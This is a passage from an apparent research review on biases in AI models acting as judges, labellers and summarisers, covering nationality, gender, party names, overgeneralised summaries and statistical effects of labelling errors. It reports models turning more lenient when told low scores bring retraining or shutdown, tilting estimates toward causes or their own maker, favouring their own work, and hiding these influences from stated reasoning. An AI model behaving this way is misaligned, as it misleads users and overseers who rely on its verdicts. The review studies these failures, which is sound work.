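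Germani and Spitale think the models guess what someone from the speaker's country would believe, then judge whether the statement fits that guess rather than whether they agree with it. The models' explanations support this. DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China, explaining that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. If this interpretation is right, the model penalises Chinese people who disagree with their government, though this may not reflect a bias against Chinese people in general.

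There is no correct level of agreement with a political statement to check these ratings against. But the two ratings of the Taiwan statement differed even though the text was the same, so at least one of them reflects something other than the text.

Labels naming a model had much smaller effects. Three of the four models agreed less with a statement when the prompt named them as its author, whereas all ten judges in the experiment by Chae and colleagues gave higher marks to work labelled as their own. The effect of a self label may not carry over from agreeing with a political claim to marking a selection of story constraints.

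### Gender and ethnicity in choices between people

Rozado tested the effect of a candidate's gender by presenting each pair of documents twice, swapping the names and gender labels the second time. A model that ignored gender would choose men and women equally often, whichever document was better.

| Situation | What the models chose | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, gender stated | Women 56.4%, men 43.6% | h = 0.26 |
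| Favourable, names only | Women 54.1%, men 45.9% | h = 0.16 |
| Unfavourable, gender stated | Women 48.7%, men 51.3% | h = −0.05 |
| Favourable, ethnicity stated | White candidates slightly less often | V = 0.035 |
| Favourable, names only (ethnicity) | Roughly equal | None detected |
| Unfavourable, ethnicity stated | No significant difference in any model | None detected |

Cohen's h measures the difference between two shares, and Cramér's V measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1. Rozado calculated h between the women's share and the men's. These add up to 100%, so each vote gained by one side is lost by the other and counts twice. Measuring from an even 50% instead lowers the first result from 0.26 to 0.13.

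Women had a significant advantage in ten of the twelve favourable situations. The two exceptions were organ allocation and the order of medical treatment. In the unfavourable situations, the only significant difference was that the models blamed men more often for relationship conflicts. Most individual models showed no significant effect of ethnicity, even in the favourable situations.

The results fit a tendency to choose women for beneficial outcomes such as promotions, rather than a broader preference for women to fare better or a habit of rating women's documents slightly higher. Either of those should lead models to choose men for layoffs about as readily as they choose women for promotions, but the models chose men for harmful outcomes only 51.3% of the time. The narrower tendency may come from the way models have learned to talk about awards and opportunities.

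Order mattered slightly more than gender. If the two effects add up, a woman listed first would receive about 64% of the favourable decisions and a woman listed second about 49%. A company that always listed the male applicant first could therefore see nearly equal results and wrongly conclude that neither order nor gender affected its judge.

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado found that models chose women's résumés more often than men's when comparing pairs, but showed no apparent gap when rating résumés one at a time. Models wrote all the documents in the 2026 report, so results could differ for real applications, in which men and women may describe themselves differently.

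### Moral judgements and the victim's sex

The gaps are much larger in some moral judgements. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered each version 50 times, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows the average answers of the seven models whose answers varied.

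| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |

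Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot answered 1 every time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 every time. These models may be impartial, but a preference cannot show when every answer is at the end of the scale.

Wherever a model showed a significant gap, it rated harm to a man as more acceptable. Not every model had a gap, and those that did differed in which kind of violence produced it. Mistral had a significant gap only for torture, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one only for abuse.

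Bolzoni and Capraro left refusals out of the averages, which hides part of the difference. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none of those about abusing a man. If each refusal counted as "strongly disagree", the model's average for abusing a woman would fall from 4.79 to 3.58, and the gap between its two averages would grow from 0.27 to about 1.5 points.

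In a second task, the direction of the bias did vary between models. Bolzoni and Capraro gave the models phrases that a child might write, for example about dolls or action figures, and asked them to imagine the writer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed stereotypically boyish phrases to girls about 28% of the time and girlish phrases to boys about 7% of the time, with non-binary writers counting as half. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1% and 31%. Two models leaned one way, three leaned the other, and five showed no significant difference.

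Repeating one question fifty times shows only that the answer is stable under that wording. Kumar and colleagues (2026), whom Bolzoni and Capraro themselves cite, found that small, irrelevant changes to a prompt weakened or removed the link between models' answers and gender stereotypes. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) partly addresses this problem by varying the content. It used 550 sentences, each in 27 versions that differed only in gender or pronoun, and found significant changes in six model families' verdicts on what is fair.

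### Inferring a ranking of outcomes

Differences like these suggest that a model may prefer some outcomes to others, but they don't measure the preference on its own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) measure it by asking a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They use the choices to calculate a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how strongly the model tends to choose it.

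Models don't always choose the same way, so the method gives each outcome a range of utilities instead of a fixed one. This is a random-utility model, of a kind named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The utility of an outcome o follows a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

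Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 0.6, the property right has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The denominator is then 1, and the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73% of the time. Adding 10 to both means would not change this probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

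In practice, the researcher starts from the observed shares and adjusts the means and variances until the formula reproduces those shares as closely as possible. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the method to 144 scenarios, which form 10,296 pairs, and asked about each pair ten times. A scenario chosen seven times out of ten gets an observed share of 0.7.

The formula can fit any preference between two outcomes, so testing it takes at least three. If a third outcome, also with a variance of 0.5, beats the parrot 73% of the time, its mean must be 1.2, and the formula predicts that it will beat the property right about 88% of the time. If the model instead prefers the property right to the third outcome, no single ranking describes its choices.

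Zhou and Ackerman ran this kind of check on seven models and four groups of outcomes. Three groups were about saving lives, which differed by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was about public policies. For each model and group, they fitted a ranking to some of the model's choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average across the 28 rankings, and at least 88.9% of the time for each ranking.

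### Objections to the rankings

The first objection is that a choice may depend on the order of the options. The usual reply is to ask in both orders and combine the answers. As with judges, though, a model that always picks the first option will then look indifferent.

Wording is a harder problem because a phrase may push every choice in the same direction. Mazeika and colleagues report robustness checks on their procedure, and random reactions to wording would make choices inconsistent, which would lower the accuracy of the predictions. But a question about "lives saved" could bring out one consistent ranking of countries, and a question about aid budgets another. Predictions of held-out choices with the same phrasing would be accurate in both cases, so high accuracy shows only that the choices are coherent under one wording.

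A forced choice also measures how consistently a model prefers an outcome, not how strongly. A model that slightly favours one outcome and picks it every time will seem to have a very strong preference. This matters for judging because a slight preference may decide a tie but shouldn't outweigh a clear difference in quality.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes affects anything it does besides choosing between them. Each model wrote for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the text won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Blind judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome in 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the incentive had no detectable effect.

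The test could detect other influences. Texts written with an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against texts written from the same prompt without it. Texts written for a clearly harmful cause won only 40.5% against texts with no stated cause, so a stated consequence can change a model's work. But the models were reacting to causes that training had probably taught them to avoid, not to the rankings that the forced choices had produced.

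This gives less reason to infer that a model will act on its ranking of outcomes, but it doesn't settle the matter for judges, because a model can tilt a close verdict by changing one word, which takes less work than improving a whole essay.

### Four conditions for a preference-driven error

A judge could make a mistake that happens to suit its preferences without making it because of them. To call a verdict a preference-driven evaluation error, four conditions should hold:

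1. Someone has measured the preference separately from the verdict.
2. The verdict is wrong by a reference.
3. The preference predicts the direction of the error.
4. Changing only the favoured outcome changes the verdict.

Suppose a model reliably prefers flood defences to a museum in forced choices. It then judges two essays, and careful readers consider the second better. In one prompt, a win for the first essay funds flood defences and a win for the second funds the museum. The other prompt swaps the prizes. All four conditions hold if the judge wrongly picks the first essay only when its win would fund the flood defences.

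The first condition prevents a circular argument in which the researcher infers a preference from an error and then uses that preference to explain the same error. The second is needed because a judge may be indifferent between two equally good essays and choose based on the prize, which shows a preference but is not a mistake about quality. The fourth excludes errors caused by the essays themselves, because the essays stay the same.

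### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) added a consequence for the scored models to the judge's instructions. Three judges labelled the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, first with no consequence and then with each of three: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently taken out of service, or high-scoring models would reach millions of users. The table shows how often each judge labelled subtly harmful answers from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, as unsafe.

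| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

All nine changes are towards leniency, but the pattern is less consistent elsewhere. On the same kind of answer from WildGuard, a second safety set, Qwen did not become more lenient under any consequence, and became slightly stricter under two. Under the threat of shutdown, DeepSeek-V3 labelled 66.3% of refusals to answer ordinary questions as unsafe, up from 55.0%.

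Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 results on the two safety sets were lenient, but they count results with no change as lenient. Their full tables show 46 falls in the share of unsafe verdicts, 16 rises and 10 cases of no change. Falls still greatly outnumber rises, although the results aren't independent, because the three consequences for each judge share a baseline. They also report average shifts between −2.2 and −3.5 points for each judge and consequence, but the same tables give averages between −0.3 and −2.6.

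Qwen's greater leniency made it more accurate on clearly safe answers, which it called unsafe 7.3% of the time instead of 10.0%. It also made Qwen less accurate on openly harmful answers, where its detection rate fell from 96.0% to 92.0%.

Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of wide deployment to make judges stricter, and they call the opposite result a paradox. It is paradoxical only if the judge is concerned about the public. A judge that wanted the tested model to do well would be lenient in all three cases, since a high score always helps the model. But the results don't establish that preference. The experiment had no control that added a sentence of similar length without a consequence, so the judges may have reacted to phrases such as "critical safety audit". It also had no condition in which a low score would help the tested model, for example by earning it more investment.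 If judges became stricter in that condition, a preference for the model's success would be a much better explanation than a general reaction to high stakes.

### Donations and the model's own maker

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned that money from a bet would go to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when no bet was mentioned, so an unaffected model would send the money to the good cause half the time.

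bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Most of the models were biased toward the good cause, but by very different amounts. The bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which means about 90% of their estimates sent the money to the good cause. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the frontier models, at 0.16, with 58% of its estimates sending the money there.

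Sycophancy might explain some of this. When the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would choose the charity, Claude models' estimates still favoured the user, though less than in the original version. The effect also doesn't require a moral cause, since it was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked.

Other tests examined whether models favour the company that made them. In one, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was another company. GPT models showed no such difference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google. Models could reasonably have read this as a question about the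 particular company, so Betley and colleagues also showed them a sceptical tweet that tagged one company, then asked whether any company would reach artificial general intelligence with language models. The results were similar.

The employer also affected which evidence the models selected. When a user asked for research on whether an interesting job matters more than a better-paid one, all the Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving if the new job was at Anthropic than if the current job was.

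In the test closest to ordinary judging, coding agents scored a file of answers that were all written by one model but labelled as the work of several. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to answers labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Both also gave higher scores to answers labelled as coming from more capable models. A shared belief about which model is better can't explain the opposite preferences, but each agent may have its own belief, and may be using the label as evidence of quality rather than wanting a particular model to score well.

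Betley and colleagues developed most of these tests on Claude models, so the results probably make Claude look worse in comparison with other models. They describe many of the biases as small. Like Gupta and colleagues, they found that models often failed to acknowledge the influence in their stated reasoning.

### Which findings meet the conditions

The table applies the four conditions to the findings above. The third condition can't strictly hold where nobody measured the preference separately, so its column records whether an assumed preference would fit the direction of the finding.

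| Finding | Preference measured separately | Verdict wrong by a reference | Direction fits | Only the outcome changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-listed person favoured | No | Yes, on average | No preference to test | No |
| Longer text favoured | No | Unclear | No preference to test | No |
| Polished text overrated | No | Yes, in selected cases | No preference to test | No |
| Authority and popularity cues | No | Yes | No preference to test | No |
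| Stated nationality | No | At least one rating is off | Varies by topic | No |
| Candidate's gender | No | Yes, on average | Only in favourable situations | Yes |
| Candidate's ethnicity | No | Barely | Too small to tell | Yes |
| Victim's sex | No | Yes, if sex is irrelevant | Yes, where there is a gap | Yes |
| Stated consequences for a model | No | Only for some answers | Usually | No |
| Donation bet | No | Yes, relative to estimates without the bet | Yes | Yes |
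| Maker named in a forecast | No | Yes, on average | Claude only | Mostly |
| Maker named on graded answers | No | Yes, on average | Claude Code, and Codex in part | No |

The first four findings are biases of attention or habit, and none of them requires the model to prefer an outcome. The donation bet comes closest in the table to showing the effect of such a preference. The preference wasn't measured separately, although few people would doubt that these models favour good causes over bad ones when asked. The assumption still needs checking, since it isn't obvious beforehand which outcome a model would favour in the naked run.

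In another experiment, Betley and colleagues first asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In a separate conversation, they asked the models to break a tie between two activities at random for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models chose the activities they had said they preferred more often than chance would predict, even when they had access to a clock they could have used to get a random number. But neither activity was the better answer, so the experiment can't show that a preference would outweigh evidence of quality.

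## Errors when models extract, summarise and label text

Nearly all the biases described so far were found in models acting as judges. An extractor usually works from a single text that someone else wrote, and usually doesn't have to choose between texts. Self-preference therefore has less opportunity to affect the result, since a preference for its own wording won't change the sample size a model reads off a page. This argument rests only on how the two tasks differ, and the experiments that come closest to testing it used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

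Other biases still have as much opportunity to affect the output. A model that summarises must choose what to include, and *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) counts unfairly favouring certain parts of the source as a form of position bias. The model must also decide how strongly to state a claim, and a model that labels must choose a label for borderline texts. Model judges rate the same statement differently when its stated author changes, which is a reason to expect similar bias in labels. However, rating agreement with a statement is a different task from labelling it, so extraction and labelling need to be tested directly.

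### Summaries that state findings too broadly

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a result. It can omit the quantity or the group studied, as in "parental warmth is protective" (linguists call such sentences generics), change a finding from the past tense to the present, or turn it into a recommendation. They counted a text as generalised if it contained at least one such claim.

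Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised claim. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
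| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |

With the accuracy prompt, Llama 3.3's summaries added generalised claims to 73 of the 80 abstracts that had none. Across all the abstracts, summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they generalised. Peters and Chin-Yee describe Llama 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely to generalise, but that figure is an odds ratio. 89% of its summaries generalised, compared with 20% of the original abstracts, or about four and a half times the share.

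Surprisingly, most models overgeneralised more when the prompt asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to. Summary length is a more mundane possible explanation. If the accuracy prompt led to longer summaries, each would contain more claims, and one overly broad claim is enough for a summary to count as overgeneralised.

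Experts had also summarised the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Their summaries did not make detectably broader claims than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised claim as the experts' summaries. However, the experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might do no better than the models.

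The count also mixes trivial changes with serious ones. In one example, an abstract said surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers, and DeepSeek changed little more than the tense, to "is associated". In another, an abstract reported that each additional healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of diabetes, and ChatGPT-4o wrote that every healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Turning a correlation into a cause matters far more to a patient, but the study's categories record only the change of tense.

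One proposed cause is that models interpret generics more broadly than authors intend, as *Generics in science communication* (2026) found for two leading models. This may distort summaries of papers that already use generics. It can't easily explain the summaries of the 73 abstracts above, because those abstracts reported their results without generics.

### When the document contradicts the model's beliefs

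An extractor can also report its own prior answer instead of the document's claim. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested this with GPT-5.2 and five smaller open models. The study selected questions that a model answered the same way under several wordings, then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an implausible one that did. For example, if a model answered that a boulder carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

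Every model did worse at answering multiple-choice questions from a passage alone when the passage contradicted its beliefs, despite being told to ignore those beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, about 31 percentage points between passages that agreed with its beliefs and implausible ones. Contradictions made little difference when the model only had to copy out the sentence that answered the question.

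GPT-5.2 also failed to follow the reverse instruction, which was to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. It was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and only 33.7% with a plausible one. It therefore has no fixed preference for its memory or for the document, since each influenced answers that were supposed to exclude it.

Sun and colleagues saw the same problem when GPT-4o judged whether answers matched a reference answer. In one case, a passage claimed that people can treat toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil, and the answer repeated the claim. The reference was simply "Yes", meaning that home treatment is possible, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with a person was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between people. If about half the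 answers were correct, GPT-4o disagreed with the person on roughly five examples, and people disagreed with each other on two or three. That difference is small enough that the statistic is less informative than the toothache example.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models warn the reader when a document conflicts with the answer they would otherwise give. They used 86 questions on health, economics and psychology that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B all reliably answered correctly. For these questions, they wrote realistic documents supporting a wrong answer. In multiple-choice tests with these documents and two older sets of false documents, the models mostly chose the document's answer on all but one dataset. Only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict.

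An extractor should repeat a document's answer even when it is false, though a medical adviser should not. In either role, the model should mention that the claim conflicts with the facts, because otherwise the user can't tell whether it is endorsing the claim or only reporting it. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their answers.

Luo and colleagues also put the documents into realistic requests, such as drafting a leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are least likely to catch. They also sometimes flagged correct documents. Language models scored both the plausibility of the documents and the responses, so these rates have the same weaknesses as other measurements that rely on model judgments.

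GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim more often than the other models, while Sonnet 5 refused more often. A correction is useful in a leaflet, but in a table of what 500 documents claim, it is an extraction error unless the model records it separately.

### Labels that follow the party name

Labelling leaves more room for prior beliefs than copying a sentence does. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) used language models to repeat an experiment that two political scientists had run on human coders. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 label each one as positive, neutral or negative towards immigration. Each model labelled every statement ten times without a party name and ten times with each of four party names.

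In otherwise identical wording, naming the Greens made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely than naming no party, and naming the centre-left Social Democrats made one 6.7 points more likely. Naming the far-right Freedom Party made a negative label 17.2 points more likely.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names sway models more than people, but their results don't establish this. The Green party's name raised positive labels by 22 points among human coders, compared with 13.9 among models. The models' shift is larger only in a second regression, which allows for differences between statements and puts it at 45.6 points. Estimates of this kind depend on how much variation is left unexplained, and models that give almost the same answer every time leave very little. Comparing the raw shares of labels that changed would be a better test.

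Using the party's name to interpret a statement is sometimes reasonable. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" is ambiguous, and a reader who knows the party will understand it better. This is a problem when a researcher uses the labels to compare parties, because the labels partly reflect the model's prior associations with them.

Removing a politician's name from a text may not hide their party from the model. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B correctly guessed a politician's party from a single tweet 64.4% of the time, and its internal activity held more information about party than its answers did. Given one tweet from each party, a simple classifier reading that activity would rank the two correctly about 94.5% of the time. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found usable signals even in words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor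 Swift". Neither result shows whether a guessed party changes a label as a stated one does, though this would be easy to test.

Human labels can lean the same way as model labels. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that sentiment towards Democratic figures moved ideology labels for news articles to the left, and sentiment towards Republican figures moved them to the right, for human experts as well as for GPT and Llama. Some of these shifts may be correct readings of the articles. Where they are errors, comparing the model's labels with those experts' labels would not reveal them.

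### A gap between two parties that does not exist

Suppose two parties each make 1,000 statements, including 200 hostile ones. An extractor identifies 90% of Party A's hostile statements but only 70% of Party B's, perhaps because it associates A with hostility or because B expresses hostility more politely. It also mislabels 5% of each party's harmless statements as hostile.

| | Party A | Party B |
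|---|---|---|
| Truly hostile | 200 | 200 |
| Hostile statements caught | 180 | 140 |
| False alarms (5% of 800) | 40 | 40 |
| Reported as hostile | 220 | 180 |

The extractor labels 22% of A's statements and 18% of B's as hostile. This gap comes entirely from labelling errors, yet the usual checks look good. The extractor labels 94% of A's statements and 90% of B's correctly, and its total of 400 hostile statements is correct. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that an analysis can be biased even when more than 90% of its labels are correct.

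Errors unrelated to party would do less harm. If the extractor caught 80% of both parties' hostile statements, it would report 200 for each and find no gap. If A really had 300 hostile statements and B had 200, it would report 275 and 200, so the gap would shrink from 100 to 75 but keep its direction. With the unequal rates, the gap could even reverse. If B really had 230 hostile statements and A had 200, the extractor would report about 200 for B and 220 for A.

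*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a general formula for this. Let Z be 1 for Party A and 0 for Party B, and let the error be the reported value minus the true one:

reported gap = true gap + Cov(Z, error) / Var(Z)

The covariance measures how much the errors vary with party. Here the average error is +0.02 for A and −0.02 for B, so it is zero overall. But the errors still add 0.04 to the gap, which is the covariance (0.01) divided by the variance of Z (0.25). These are the four points in the example. An error of +0.02 for both parties would add nothing. In the regression example in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), a uniform error likewise leaves the estimated slope essentially unchanged.

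More data doesn't shrink the false gap because the formula for it doesn't include sample size. With 1,000 statements per party, the four-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, already enough for statistical significance at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 per party, it is still four points but about seven standard errors from zero. The larger sample reduces random error but not the bias, so the researcher becomes more certain of a false result.

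### How the choice of model changes a study

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a similar problem with 10,000 patient records. A researcher wants to know whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse reactions than an older drug, and relies on an annotator to find the reactions in doctors' notes. The true effect is a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
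|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% to the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% to the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The third annotator's estimate is only slightly further from the truth than the first's (0.43 against 0.38). But its errors are random, which makes an effect look smaller, and a cautious researcher can allow for that. The two accurate annotators err in opposite directions, and a researcher can't tell from their accuracy which direction each one errs in.

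Yang and Wang then had eight models grade essays from a real trial of literacy lessons with 5,494 pupils. Human marks gave a standardised effect of 0.44 for the lessons. All eight models' marks also gave positive effects, but smaller ones, from 0.19 for Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B. Noise in the models' marks probably explains part of the difference, since noise makes a standardised effect smaller. It doesn't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-oss-120B, whose marks agreed best with the human ones, did not produce the closest estimate.

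The second case was a study that had found that Russian state television news credits officials for good economic developments more than it blames them for bad ones. With the same texts and analysis, some models' labels reproduced that finding, while other models' labels supported the opposite.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as finding the stance of a tweet, and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels gave.

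| Source of labels | False effect found | Real effect missed | Effect reversed | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The combined risk is half the sum of the other three columns, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. By this measure, the smallest Llama model's labels were barely better than random ones. Random labels obscure nearly every real effect but seldom produce a false one. The most informative result is in the first column, where GPT-4o's labels produced a false effect more than three times as often as random labels. Errors that correlate with the groups would cause this, as they do in the two-party example.

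Some of these wrong conclusions are mild. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and a model's labels give 0.04, the results count as opposite although they hardly differ. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. Baumann and colleagues used only random baselines, so it is unclear how often a second team of human coders would have overturned the first team's conclusions.

High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels scored 93% on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The researchers' regression explained only 15% of the total variation, and differences in F1 accounted for 7.7% of the explained part.

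A dishonest researcher could also try every model and prompt until one gave the desired result. In the same study, at least one combination produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. A high rate is unsurprising with this many attempts, since 18 models and five prompts make 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. For 68.3% of the real effects, some combination gave a significant result in the opposite direction, which is harder to explain by the number of attempts.

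### A model reading its own earlier output

A model may extract facts from a report it wrote earlier, or summarise its own summary. There seems to be no published test of whether it then misses more errors or drops more qualifications than it would with an equally good text by another author. In the closest experiments, models answered questions from passages they had written.

In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) found no significant self-preference overall. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B rewrote 2,000 human passages without changing the facts. Each model then answered questions when given a human passage and a machine-written one. When both passages contained the same answer, the researchers asked the model which it had used, so this part of the result relies on the model's own report. When the passages contained different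 answers, the model's answer showed which one it had used.

The same models did favour machine-written text when they rated passages for quality. On one collection, GPT-3.5 rated Llama's passages highest, with an average of 4.19 out of 5, followed by its own at 4.13 and the human ones at 4.00. When the prompt asked how suitable a passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5's preference was no longer significant. Llama's preference for its own passages over human ones shrank from 0.37 to 0.23 points on one collection but grew from 0.24 to 0.56 on the other.

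*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), the question-answering study that Żatuchin reanalysed, found that models relied more on their own passages. Żatuchin's reanalysis gave a p-value of 1/24 (0.042), the smallest possible with four models, because there are only 24 ways to match readers with writers.

The two studies may have got different results because those passages restated the model's own beliefs. Chen, Jin and colleagues had the models reword passages written by people, so only the style was the model's own, and the preference largely disappeared. This fits the evidence from judges that shared beliefs matter more than style, though the studies differ in other ways too.

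*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that a translation test built from source texts a model had written favoured that model, even when it had not written the reference translations. This is a bias in the test material, and the result does not show how well a model reads its own text.

A model checking its own report would probably miss mistakes that match its beliefs, because it would detect no conflict. Broad claims could also build up over repeated summaries, whoever wrote the first one. ChatGPT-4o broadened the claims in 48 of the 80 cautious medical abstracts and narrowed them in only 3 of the 20 that were already broad. If it treated its own summaries the same way, the share with a broad claim would rise from 20% to 65% after one round and about 76% after two. Nobody has measured the second round, and a model might handle a short summary differently from an abstract.

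## What reduces these errors

These errors have different causes, so a remedy for one may not reduce another. A vote among several judges can outweigh one judge's bias, but it won't correct a mistake that most of them make. Removing the author's name stops a judge from reacting to the name, but the judge may still favour the author's wording.

### Errors that one judge makes alone

A panel decides by majority vote, so it helps most when its members make different mistakes. Suppose five judges each wrongly pass 20% of the tests that a program fails, and their errors are independent. The majority then wrongly passes only about 6% of those tests.

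The vote also limits the effect of a member favouring its own work, because its vote changes the result only when the other four split two against two. In this example, that happens on about 15% of failed tests. GPT-5's wrong-pass rate was 36 points higher for its own programs than for other models'. A member with that gap would raise the panel's error rate on that member's programs by only about 5.5 points.

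Pombal and colleagues built such a panel with one large judge from each of five model families. The table shows the overestimation ratio on LiveCodeBench when each model judges its own programs alone and when the panel judges them.

| Author of the programs | Judging itself | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
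| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

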